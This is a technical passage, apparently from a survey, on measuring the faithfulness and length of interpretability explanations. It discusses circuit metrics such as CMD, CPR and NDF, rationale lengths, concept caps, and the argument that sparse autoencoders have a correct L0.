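$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f|\,dk \;\geq\; \left|\int_0^1 (1 - f)\,dk\right| = |1 - \text{CPR}|$$

A CPR of 3.20 therefore implies a CMD of at least 2.20. The likely explanation is that the CPR circuits keep the edges with the highest positive scores, while the CMD circuits keep those with the largest scores of either sign, including edges that hurt performance. A reader of the tables might think that one set of circuits achieved both scores.

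In the competition, an entry that filtered out edges with inconsistent effects did especially well on CMD, and one that averaged the scores of several existing methods did best on CPR. Arad and colleagues conclude that "the best method appears to depend on the chosen metric".

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found something similar with their method, JuntaLearner, which learns which groups of components matter together. They compared it with an earlier method, Matryoshka Attribution, on twelve model-task combinations from MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CRS, and it also had the higher CPR, mostly because of faithfulness above 1. Its curves rose earlier than JuntaLearner's, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 against 0.24. Matryoshka Attribution's average was even worse than the 0.749 of a method that recovers nothing until it keeps every edge.

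CMD seems the better choice for explaining what a model does, since a circuit that is three times as confident as the model describes it poorly. CPR is more useful for finding the parts that help. Doing better on either score is not a good reason to call a method better in general.

### One circuit per prompt

MIB scores one circuit per task over many prompts. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead look for a separate circuit for each prompt, or query, to explain why a model gave a particular answer to, say, one medical question. Under an edge budget $N$, every query gets a circuit with exactly $N$ edges, and a method's score is the average faithfulness of these circuits. They repeat this over a range of budgets, using eleven from 500 to 300,000 edges for multiple-choice questions.

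The faithfulness measure needs a baseline for each question. The baseline replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and leaves the options unchanged, so the circuit has to account for the difference that the actual question makes.

The usual faithfulness ratio works badly on single questions. Its denominator is the full model's score on the original prompts minus its score on the altered ones. This difference is usually large over a whole task, but on a single question it can be close to zero or even negative. Wu and Barez give three examples from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using the model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The three middle columns show the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

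| Query | Edges | Model, original question | Model, altered question | Circuit | Usual faithfulness | NDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On query 2, removing the question made the model more confident in the right answer, so the denominator is negative. As a result, the circuit scores above 1 even though it favours the right answer less than the model does.

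The last column is their replacement, normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF). Write $L$ for the score being explained, $M$ for the model, $C$ for the circuit, $q$ for the query and $q'$ for its altered version. Then

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

NDF is 1 minus a fraction, which is the distance between the circuit's output and the model's, divided by the distance between the model's outputs on the original and altered questions. The fraction is capped at 1. NDF is therefore 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly, and it falls equally whether the circuit's output is above or below the model's. It reaches 0 when the circuit's output is as far from the model's as the output on the altered question is, and stays there beyond that distance. In terms of the usual ratio $f$, NDF is $1 - \min(|1 - f|, 1)$, where $|1 -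 f|$ is the quantity inside the CMD integral.

The cap prevents one strange query from dominating an average, but it discards information. Queries 1 and 3 both get zero, although the circuit is 0.14 from the model on query 1 and 1.09 on query 3. NDF still divides by the effect of the question, so queries with small effects remain the easiest to fail.

### Small circuits for single questions

Finding a good circuit from one query was hard. On MMLU astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to do better than choosing edges at random. Such questions may use a large part of the model, or the method may have been choosing the wrong edges.

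Wu and Barez noticed that when the circuit found from a query failed, a circuit found from a paraphrase of it sometimes worked. They turned this into a method called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidate circuits and not the number of edges:

1. A language model writes nine paraphrases of the question.
2. EAP-IG scores every edge on the original question and on each paraphrase.
3. Each of the ten sets of scores gives a circuit of the required size.
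4. All ten circuits run on the original question, and the one with the highest NDF wins.

On MMLU, circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, reached an average NDF of about 0.6. EAP-IG on the original question alone needed about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to match that. Much of the apparent size of these circuits therefore came from the search method. In Llama-3-8B, a larger model, best-of-N circuits with 0.3% of the edges reached 0.4 on astronomy questions. EAP-IG alone did not reach that level even with 300,000 edges.

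Choosing the best of ten circuits by the same score that appears in the results is bound to raise that score. To measure this effect, Wu and Barez took the best of ten random circuits, which scored near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain the result. When they removed the chosen circuits, the rest of the model scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU, similar to random circuits.

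They describe an NDF of 0.6 as recovering about 60% of the model's performance. More exactly, the circuit's distance from the model averages 40% of the effect of the question, after capping, and a circuit can score 0.6 by being either too confident or not confident enough. Random circuits are also a better baseline than zero, and the gain over them is about 0.4 to 0.5. Even 1.3% of the model is 5,000 edges, and Wu and Barez acknowledge that people find even hundreds hard to inspect.

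Some evidence suggests that NDF measures something useful. For each of 32 prompts where GPT-2 showed strong gender bias, Wu and Barez compared the best and worst of ten circuits. They used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related latents in each circuit and set those latents to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits (the model's raw output scores) with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst. The reduction per latent was also about five times as large with the best circuits, so their advantage did not come merely from containing more gender-related latents.

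### Averaging before or after dividing

Wu and Barez take the ratio of the circuit's and the model's scores on each query and then average the ratios. Vaidyanathan and colleagues average each set of scores over all prompts first and then take the ratio. The same choice came up earlier with the fraction of variance explained, but it matters more for circuits. Squared errors can't cancel because they are never negative, whereas a circuit's errors can, because its score may be too high on one prompt and too low on another.

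Let $g_n$ be the effect on the full model of switching from the altered version of prompt $n$ to the original, and let $c_n$ be the same effect in the circuit. The two approaches are

$$\text{pooled faithfulness} = \frac{\sum_n c_n}{\sum_n g_n} \qquad\qquad \text{mean per-prompt deviation} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{P}\left|1 - \frac{c_n}{g_n}\right|$$

where $P$ is the number of prompts. Suppose the model's effects on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.3. Pooled faithfulness is $3.9/4.1$, or 0.95, which looks excellent. The per-prompt ratios are 0.9 and 3, so the deviations are 0.1 and 2, with a mean of 1.05. A circuit that did nothing at all would have a mean deviation of 1, so by this measure the circuit is worse than useless. Mean NDF is 0.45, because the second prompt's score stops at 0.

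Most of this disagreement comes from weighting, since the first prompt counts forty times as much as the second in the pooled ratio. Some also comes from errors cancelling, because the circuit is 0.4 too low on one prompt and 0.2 too high on the other. Adding the absolute errors before dividing gives a deviation of $0.6/4.1$, or 0.15, three times the pooled deviation of 0.05.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defends pooling partly because it matches how researchers find circuits for a task. Discovery methods average each edge's importance over all prompts, which amounts to explaining the model's total effect, so it is reasonable to judge the circuit on that total.

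Their other reason is that very bad scores on individual prompts often come from dividing by the model's own effect when that effect is small. They found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small, aiming for 826 edges each. Most prompts of one type had low deviations, but one had a deviation of about 20. Extreme deviations tended to occur on prompts where the model's own effect was close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended instead to be larger on prompts with larger effects.

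Scores on a single prompt are also erratic as circuits grow. On the worst prompt, the deviation was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in larger circuits. Wu and colleagues point out that a small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence. They therefore also use a pessimistic version of the score, which assigns each circuit the worst deviation found at its own size or any larger one:

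$$\bar{U}(m) = \max_{\hat{m} \geq m} U(\hat{m})$$

Here $U(m)$ is the deviation with $m$ edges. The 31-edge circuit would get no credit for its lucky match. This way of scoring over a range of sizes is stricter than using an area, because a good score at one size can't make up for a bad one at a larger size.

### What pooling can hide

The defence of pooling is convincing when the model barely reacts to a prompt and the circuit is slightly off, but less so when the circuit gives the wrong answer. Suppose a circuit matches the model exactly on nine prompts, each with an effect of 4, but has an effect of −0.4 on a tenth prompt where the model's effect is 0.4. Pooled faithfulness is $35.6/36.4$, or 98%, although the circuit's effect has the wrong sign on a tenth of the prompts.

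Wu and colleagues report a real case of this. They took a circuit found on one subject-verb agreement prompt and used it on another. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, while the first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more. The circuits found on the two prompts shared only 13% of their combined edges. A few such prompts among many easy ones would hardly change a pooled score.

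These failures may also be systematic. Wu and colleagues found that models use different circuits for different sentence templates, even when a person would consider the task the same. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a circuit found on one variant of the names task had a faithfulness of 0.33 on ordinary two-person prompts and −0.18 on prompts with three people. Pooling all of these prompts would give a single score between these two. Pooling within each template would avoid most problems with small denominators and still show which templates the circuit fails on.

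### Equal edge counts for unequal queries

Giving every query the same $N$ makes methods easy to compare, but the average score doesn't show how many edges each query needs. Suppose one question reaches an NDF of 1 with 500 edges, while another stays at 0 until it has 50,000. Between those sizes their average is 0.5, the same as for two questions that both stay at 0.5. But in the first pair, a 5,000-edge circuit is ten times larger than one question needs and too small to be useful for the other.

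Wu and colleagues give a reason to expect such large differences. On prompts where the model's effect was small, importance was spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size captured a smaller share of the total. They say this partly explains why extreme per-prompt scores are mostly harmless. But it also means that 826 edges explain less of what the model does on those prompts, no matter how one averages the scores. The average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU could likewise combine questions that need far fewer than 5,000 edges with others that need far more.

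## The case for fixing quality and comparing the length each input needs

Wu and Barez gave every question a circuit with the same number of edges and compared faithfulness. Researchers can instead set a standard of faithfulness, find the shortest explanation that meets it on each input, and compare the lengths. The results would then show that one of the two questions needed 500 edges and the other needed 50,000.

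The main argument for fixing quality and comparing length is that people want an explanation they can rely on, kept as short as possible, and rarely have a particular length in mind.

### The shortest explanation that is good enough

Let $Q(x, E)$ be the faithfulness of explanation $E$ on input $x$, let $|E|$ be its number of parts, and let $\tau$ be the standard. The length that the input needs is

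$$L_\tau(x) = \min\{\,|E| : Q(x,E) \geq \tau\,\}$$

An explanation of this length that meets the standard is a minimal sufficient explanation. An input can have several.

Finding the shortest explanation that meets the standard can require checking every combination of parts, and a 30-word sentence has over a billion. Most methods instead rank the parts by importance and add them from the top until the explanation meets the standard. The length they find, $\hat{L}_\tau(x)$, can equal or exceed the true minimum. For example, a model might need both "not" and "bad" to classify a review. If the ranking puts "not" first and "bad" ninth, the search returns nine words even though two are enough. Averaging over many inputs doesn't remove this error, because the search can overestimate the minimum length but never underestimate it.

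A search may not find the shortest explanation. This can mislead a comparison between two dictionaries or two models, since one may seem to need longer explanations only because the search works less well on it. It isn't a problem when two search methods explain the same model with the same kind of parts. The true minimum is then the same for both, so the shorter result is better.

A small explanation can also meet the standard by luck, as the 31-edge circuit did in the previous section. The same remedy works here, which is to count an explanation only if all the larger ones in the ranking also meet the standard.

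Comparing lengths at fixed quality still requires choosing how to normalize quality. In the earlier two-token example, a standard of 0.25 for the error requires two latents on token A and six on token B, while a standard of 6.25% for the unexplained share requires four on each.

### Inputs that never reach the standard

Some inputs may not reach the standard at any length the method allows. Leaving them out rewards the method that fails more often, as these invented lengths show:

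| Input | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | never | 30 |
| 4 | never | 50 |
| Mean of the successes | 10 | 24 |

Method B does better on every input, but its mean explanation length is more than twice A's because only B's mean includes the two hard inputs. Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients outlive a study, and the same kind of solution works here. For each length $k$, researchers can report the share of all inputs that a method explains with $k$ parts or fewer, counting failures as not yet explained. That share is 25% for A and 50% for B at a length of 10, and 50% for A and 100% for B at a length of 50.

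How often explanations fail to reach the quality standard depends on their kind. Explanations made of words or edges can reach any standard if they grow large enough, because the full text always reproduces a classifier's output and the full model always reproduces its own behaviour. A sparse autoencoder may leave some error however many latents are active.

### Highlighted words

Researchers who explain text classifiers by highlighting words, called a rationale, were dealing with the problem of length before sparse autoencoders became common in work on language models. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. It scores a rationale $r$ for a text $x$ in two ways, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted:

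$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r) \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses without the highlighted words, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it loses when it sees only those words, so lower is better. A minimal sufficient rationale is the shortest one whose sufficiency score is below some limit.

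ERASER uses preset lengths instead of looking for that rationale. Many methods give every word an importance score, so someone has to choose how many words to keep. DeYoung and colleagues suggested the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. They also averaged each method's evaluation scores over five lengths: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. This avoids depending on one cutoff, much as an area over circuit sizes does. But the datasets' average text lengths range from 16 to 4,761 tokens, so the top 1% is less than one token in one dataset and about 48 in another. DeYoung and colleagues hoped the benchmark would encourage methods whose rationales adapt to the input.

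Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, let the length vary from text to text. Their procedure is:

1. Score every word with a standard importance method.
2. Remove the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a cap.
3. Each time, measure how far the model's output moves from its output on the full text.
4. Keep the length at which the output moved furthest.

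Rationale length was capped at 20% of the text on three datasets and 10% on Evidence Inference, a set of abstracts from medical trials. Average length fell to 15–16% on the three datasets and 7% on Evidence Inference. On the two datasets with long texts, comprehensiveness usually rose despite the shorter rationales, by up to half in one case. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, comprehensiveness stayed level or fell. Sufficiency mostly got worse, as expected with fewer words.

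The gain in comprehensiveness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the procedure chooses the length at which removing the words changes the output most, and comprehensiveness measures nearly the same thing. The procedure also has no standard to meet. Removing more words usually changes the output more, so the chosen length depends heavily on the cap. Chrysostomou and Aletras repeated the experiment with twice the cap, and average lengths roughly doubled:

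| Dataset | Average length with the original cap | Average length with twice the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AG (news topics) | 15.8% | 33.2% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| Evidence Inference | 7.5% | 14.7% |

If these lengths reflected what each text needed, raising the cap would have affected only the texts whose explanations had reached it. The larger cap did help in some cases. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", a 20% cap allowed only "incredibly", while a 40% cap allowed "incredibly dull".

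Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried stopping the search once adding more words changed the output by less than a small threshold. This worked poorly on long texts because the search stopped too early. A rule based on the gain from the next word can fail when two words matter only together, which is a reason to stop at a fixed standard of quality instead.

Their experiments also show that a coarse search can increase measured length. To save time, they tested removing words in steps of 2% or 5% of the text instead of one at a time. On Evidence Inference, average length rose from 6.5% with single words to 7.3% with 2% steps and 8.3% with 5% steps. The model and importance methods were the same throughout, so the coarser search alone made the rationales up to 27% longer, and it also made them slightly less comprehensive.

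### Circuits that reach a target loss

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) fixed quality and compared explanation size in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value. They measured circuit size by counting edges, which are the nonzero weights between the remaining parts, and took the geometric mean over tasks so that one very large circuit would not dominate the result.

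Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The ratio was similar at target losses other than 0.15. In the opposite test, the researchers removed only the circuit, and performance on the task dropped sharply.

These sizes depend on a thorough search. Gao and colleagues trained a switch for every node, such as a neuron or an attention channel, to keep both the loss and the number of nodes low. They tuned the search separately for each model and task, with 32 rounds of eight runs. Results were poor in the first rounds but far better by the end. Keeping the nodes with the highest importance scores instead gave much larger circuits at every target loss. The full search still left some nodes that hardly mattered, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they studied closely. The circuit for closing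 strings ended up with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

Part of the sixteenfold gap could come from the search method, which removes nodes and counts every nonzero weight between two remaining nodes as an edge. If ten neurons in a dense model read from ten channels, they add 100 edges, whether or not the task needs them all. A search that removed individual edges might therefore shrink dense circuits more than sparse ones. But an edge in a sparse model may be easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights of a dense model.

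The standard also affects what the shortest circuit contains, because a search for the shortest explanation will drop anything not needed to meet it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced removed activations with values from a paired prompt that had a different answer. Small circuits then scored well but left out important steps. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so a circuit could pass the test without the part that copies the name.

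Gao and colleagues used one circuit for all of a task's prompts and applied the target to the average loss across them. Each circuit's size therefore shows what the task needs overall, but individual prompts may need a much smaller circuit or may miss the target. Finding the size each input needs would require running the search on every prompt, which would take far more computation.

### The argument for a cap on concepts

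Some researchers fix length because they think quality means little when explanations can be long. Their argument comes from concept bottleneck models, which classify images in two steps. One layer scores the image on named concepts, such as "red beak" or "striped wings". A final linear layer combines these scores into a score for each class, so the concepts with nonzero weights serve as the explanation.

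With enough concepts, high accuracy does not show that the concepts mean anything. Let $z$ be the list of $d$ numbers that an image network produces, and let $W$ be a linear classifier that works well on it. Replace the concept layer with a random matrix $R$, so that the "concept scores" are $c = Rz$. If there are at least $d$ concepts, $R$ almost certainly loses no information, and a matrix $R^{+}$ exists that undoes it. Then

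$$Wz = (W R^{+})\,c$$

A final layer with weights $W R^{+}$ makes exactly the same predictions as the original classifier, even if someone assigned the concept names at random. But it generally needs nearly all the concepts for every class, and a cap prevents it from using that many.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) proposes the Number of Effective Concepts (NEC) as a way to control this. With $C$ classes and final-layer weights $W_F$, NEC is the average number of nonzero weights per class:

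$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\big[(W_F)_{ij} \neq 0\big]$$

Researchers can then compare models' accuracy at the same NEC, such as 5. Random concepts give low accuracy at that NEC because five of them carry little of the information in $z$.

Fixing accuracy and counting concepts could also help identify random concepts, since they would need far more per class than meaningful ones. But this works only if a few meaningful concepts are enough to reach the required accuracy. If the explanation must match the original network's accuracy, both kinds might need hundreds, and with that many, even random concepts succeed. So the argument for capping the number of concepts is an argument against accuracy requirements that only very long explanations can meet.

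NEC, like mean L0, is an average, so it hides how unevenly concepts are spread across classes. It also counts classifier weights, so it cannot show whether some images of a class need more concepts than others.

### Explanations in plain text

Text explanations have no obvious natural length. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation using only that description. They first trained both models on summaries of up to 150–200 words, which gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that allowed better reconstruction, and FVE rose to 0.6 to 0.8.

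The descriptions must be under 500 tokens, partly so that they cannot just repeat a long input. Below that limit, the basic reward does not favour shorter text. The researchers compared stages of training by plotting test scores against FVE, so the plots do not show whether the better descriptions were also longer.

Some of that length carries information. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compress the descriptions to two or three sentences, FVE fell substantially, while translating them into French made little difference. But training can remove much of the length with little effect on FVE. An experiment in *nla explanations can be shortened without harming* used the open model Qwen3-8B and subtracted a small penalty per token from the reward. The lightest penalty cut length by 28% and left FVE almost unchanged (0.007 higher). Doubling the penalty cut length by about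 40% and lowered FVE by 0.015.

The two results are compatible. In the first, the reconstructing model received summaries unlike the text it was trained on, whereas in the second, both models learned to use shorter text. Descriptions from models trained without a penalty are therefore a poor guide to how much text an activation needs. Even the shorter descriptions may be too long, because their length was still falling when training stopped.

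Under the heaviest penalty, most descriptions just repeated the last few words of the input, or only the final token. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a model to rebuild activations from only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A 12-token quotation would therefore meet a standard of 0.6 average FVE, but the reader would learn nothing that wasn't already in the text.

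Bazzani and Mossing capped every version at 150 tokens, which makes comparisons fairer but does not ensure that the descriptions are equally informative. When they penalized false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the original version wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalized version mentioned a "likely university setting".

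They also found that better reconstruction does not always make a description more useful. One test checked whether descriptions mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem, and another whether they revealed when a passage of prose was written. Scores on both rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Someone using the descriptions for either purpose would do better to require a minimum score on the relevant test than a minimum FVE.

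## The case that there is a correct number of active features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value. If a language model builds its activations by adding up features, they argue, then some definite number of features is active on the average token. An autoencoder with a very different L0 will learn latents that mix several features together. The approaches so far instead treat L0 as a choice for researchers, who may match it across methods, examine how it varies or keep it as low as a quality standard allows.

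If there is a correct number of active features, the sparsity–fidelity curve can favour the wrong dictionary. The blog post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* rejects two assumptions behind the curve: that the autoencoder with better reconstruction at a given L0 is the better one, and that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other.

### A toy model with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Their smallest dataset has five features, which are directions at right angles to each other in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0, the average number of active features per input, is 2. An activation is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a random strength. When one of the features, $f_0$, is active, the other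 four are more likely to be active too.

They trained BatchTopK autoencoders on these activations because BatchTopK allows a fractional average L0. With an L0 of 2, each latent matched one feature exactly. For an L0 of 1.8, they started training from this solution, so that any change would have to come from the training objective. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of $f_0$'s direction, but none of one another's.

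Reversing the correlation made the same four latents pick up a negative amount of $f_0$, and removing it eliminated the mixing. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two rarely appear together.

A larger dataset has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. The true L0 is 11.

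| L0 of the autoencoder | What the latents represent |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | every latent is a mixture, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | each latent matches one feature |
| 18 | some latents are mixtures, but many are still correct |

### Why mixing lowers the error

Suppose features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active with a strength of 1, but the autoencoder can use only one latent. If that latent points exactly along $f_1$, the reconstruction misses $f_2$ completely and the squared error is 1. Now tilt the latent slightly towards $f_2$, so that its direction is $(f_1 + \varepsilon f_2)/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}$. The errors become

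$$\text{both active: } \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{only } f_1 \text{ active: } \frac{\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 when both features are active and rises from 0 to 0.01 when only $f_1$ is. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless inputs with $f_1$ alone are more than about 20 times as common as inputs with both. Even then, a small enough tilt helps, because the benefit shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the cost in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.

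Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version for TopK autoencoders. If some inputs have more active features than the number of latents the autoencoder can use, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the squared error, so training will move away from that dictionary regardless of where it starts.

The proof does not fully match the experiments. It predicts some positive mixing whenever two features are sometimes active together, even if they are uncorrelated, but the five-feature experiment showed none in that case. The likely reason is that the proof assumes an autoencoder without bias vectors. A decoder bias can supply the average of whatever the latents leave out, so the latents only have to correct for departures from that average. The sign of the correlation then determines the sign of the mixing.

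The paper also has a worked example in which $f_1$ is active alone on 40% of inputs, both features are active on 40%, and neither is active on the rest. With one latent per input, the true directions give an average error of 0.4. Replacing the first latent with a 60/40 mixture of $f_1$ and $f_2$ reduces this to 0.154. A still worse dictionary, with one latent along $f_1$ and the other halfway between $f_1$ and $f_2$, would have no error because $f_2$ never occurs alone.

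### How the true dictionary scores

Because the toy features are known, researchers can give an autoencoder the true dictionary and see where it falls on the curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with the 50-feature dataset. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a blog post on the same problem, includes a similar test with 20 features.

| Dataset | True L0 | L0 in the test | Squared error, true dictionary | Squared error, trained dictionary |
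| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 features | 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50 features | 11 | 5 | 4.88 | 2.73 |

In both tests, a researcher who relied on the curve would reject the true dictionary. With 50 features and an L0 of 1, the trained latents have almost no relation to the true features, yet their error is lower than the true dictionary's. This conflict disappears at the true L0, where training finds the true dictionary by itself.

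A dictionary of mixtures describes more of the activation with five latents, so it is better for compression. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count it as worse because researchers want to label latents and use them one at a time. In steering, for example, researchers often try to change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to its activations. If the latent is a mixture, this also adds every other feature in the mixture, possibly in a combination that never occurs in real text.

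### Too many active latents

When L0 is too high, the autoencoder can use more latents than an input has features, so it can reconstruct the input in several ways. For instance, it can reconstruct an activation that contains only $f_1$ by combining one latent that points along $f_1 + f_2$ with another that points along $f_1 - f_2$. Minimizing squared error does not favor the true features over such combinations.

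It is less clear how much damage setting L0 too high does. With 50 features and an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct. In *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, L0 was too high by about the same factor (8, against a true L0 of 5), but most latents were badly wrong.

Better evidence suggests that starting with L0 too high is safer than starting with it too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed L0 gradually during training on the 50-feature dataset. Autoencoders that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the true features. Those that started at 2 and went up to 11 still had many mixed latents at the end.

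### Estimating the correct L0

For real models, researchers need a way to find the correct L0 without knowing the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the fact that latents containing the same feature point in similar directions. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

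Suppose two latents represent different, orthogonal features, but each also contains an amount $\gamma$ of a third feature. Their cosine similarity is then $\gamma^2$ instead of 0, or 0.09 if $\gamma = 0.3$. When many latents are mixed in this way, $c_{\text{dec}}$ therefore rises.

On the 50-feature dataset, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. The minimum stayed close to the true L0 even with the features packed into 40 dimensions, where they have to overlap. JumpReLU autoencoders gave the same result. They also tended to settle near an L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights, so good training methods may partly find the correct L0 on their own.

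The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. An autoencoder with 25 latents cannot represent all 50 features and does best by learning the 25 most common ones, of which 7.6 are active on average. For autoencoders of that size, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 near 7.6. Even then, the latents mixed some features, because having too few latents also encourages mixing.

Description length is another way to choose L0, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that it requires autoencoders with nearly equal reconstruction and so cannot be used to choose an L0 for a given dictionary size.

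### Results on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, at a range of L0 values. They checked $c_{\text{dec}}$ independently with over 100 sparse probing tasks, which test how well a simple classifier can detect a known concept from a handful of latents.

On Llama, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum, as in the toy model. On layer 5 of Gemma, it was high at low L0, fell steeply, and then stayed almost flat over a wide range. In both models the steep part ended at an L0 of about 200, which is also where probing worked best. They estimated the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they checked had an L0 below 100.

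The agreement with probing is good evidence that a very low L0 harms the latents, because $c_{\text{dec}}$ uses no labels. Gao and colleagues also found in 2024 that probing scores on GPT-2 small rise and then fall as $k$ increases. The evidence for any exact value is weaker. On layer 5 of Gemma, the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ was somewhere in the flat region, so the estimate of 200 comes from judging by eye where the curve bends. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

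A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ also doesn't show that a dictionary is correct. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a random dictionary would have a very low $c_{\text{dec}}$. The measure is useful only for comparing autoencoders trained on the same activations.

### An L0 that is both too high and too low

At some values of L0, a single number may not describe what has gone wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the projection of Gemma's layer 12 activations onto each latent's direction in four BatchTopK autoencoders. This projection should be close to zero on most inputs if the latent represents one rare feature, but will more often be strongly positive or negative if the latent mixes several features.

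| L0 | Distribution of projections |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | wide around zero |
| 200 | narrow around zero |
| 750 | even narrower around zero, with a large separate hump above 10 |
| 2,000 | wide around zero |

They suspect that some latents are purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others are more mixed. An L0 of 750 would then be too high for some latents and too low for others, because BatchTopK's single threshold cannot suit them all. This would fit JumpReLU's advantage at high L0, mentioned earlier. But the histogram pools all the latents, so it doesn't show which ones improved or confirm that this is the cause.

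If the explanation is correct, a correct mean L0 does not guarantee correct latents. Mean L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so errors in individual rates can cancel. Suppose one feature is present on 1% of inputs and another on 2%. If their latents fire on 2% and 1% of inputs respectively, both latents are wrong, but their rates still add up to the correct 3%.

Errors can also cancel across inputs, because the true number of active features varies between inputs. In the 50-feature dataset, that number has a standard deviation of nearly 3 if the features are independent.

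Comparing methods at equal L0 can also favor one of them. On layer 12, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK but about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. A comparison at 200 would test BatchTopK at its best L0 and JumpReLU below its best. Comparing each at its best L0 would avoid this, but researchers would first have to agree on how to identify it.

### SynthSAEBench

Fifty features at right angles are a long way from a language model. *SynthSAEBench*, also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, applies the same approach on a much larger scale. It has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and several properties meant to resemble real activations:

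- The features overlap, because there are over 20 times as many features as dimensions.
- A few features are common and most are rare, as with words in English.
- Two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies. A feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and features at the same level, such as "dog" and "bird", exclude each other.
- Random correlations link the features.

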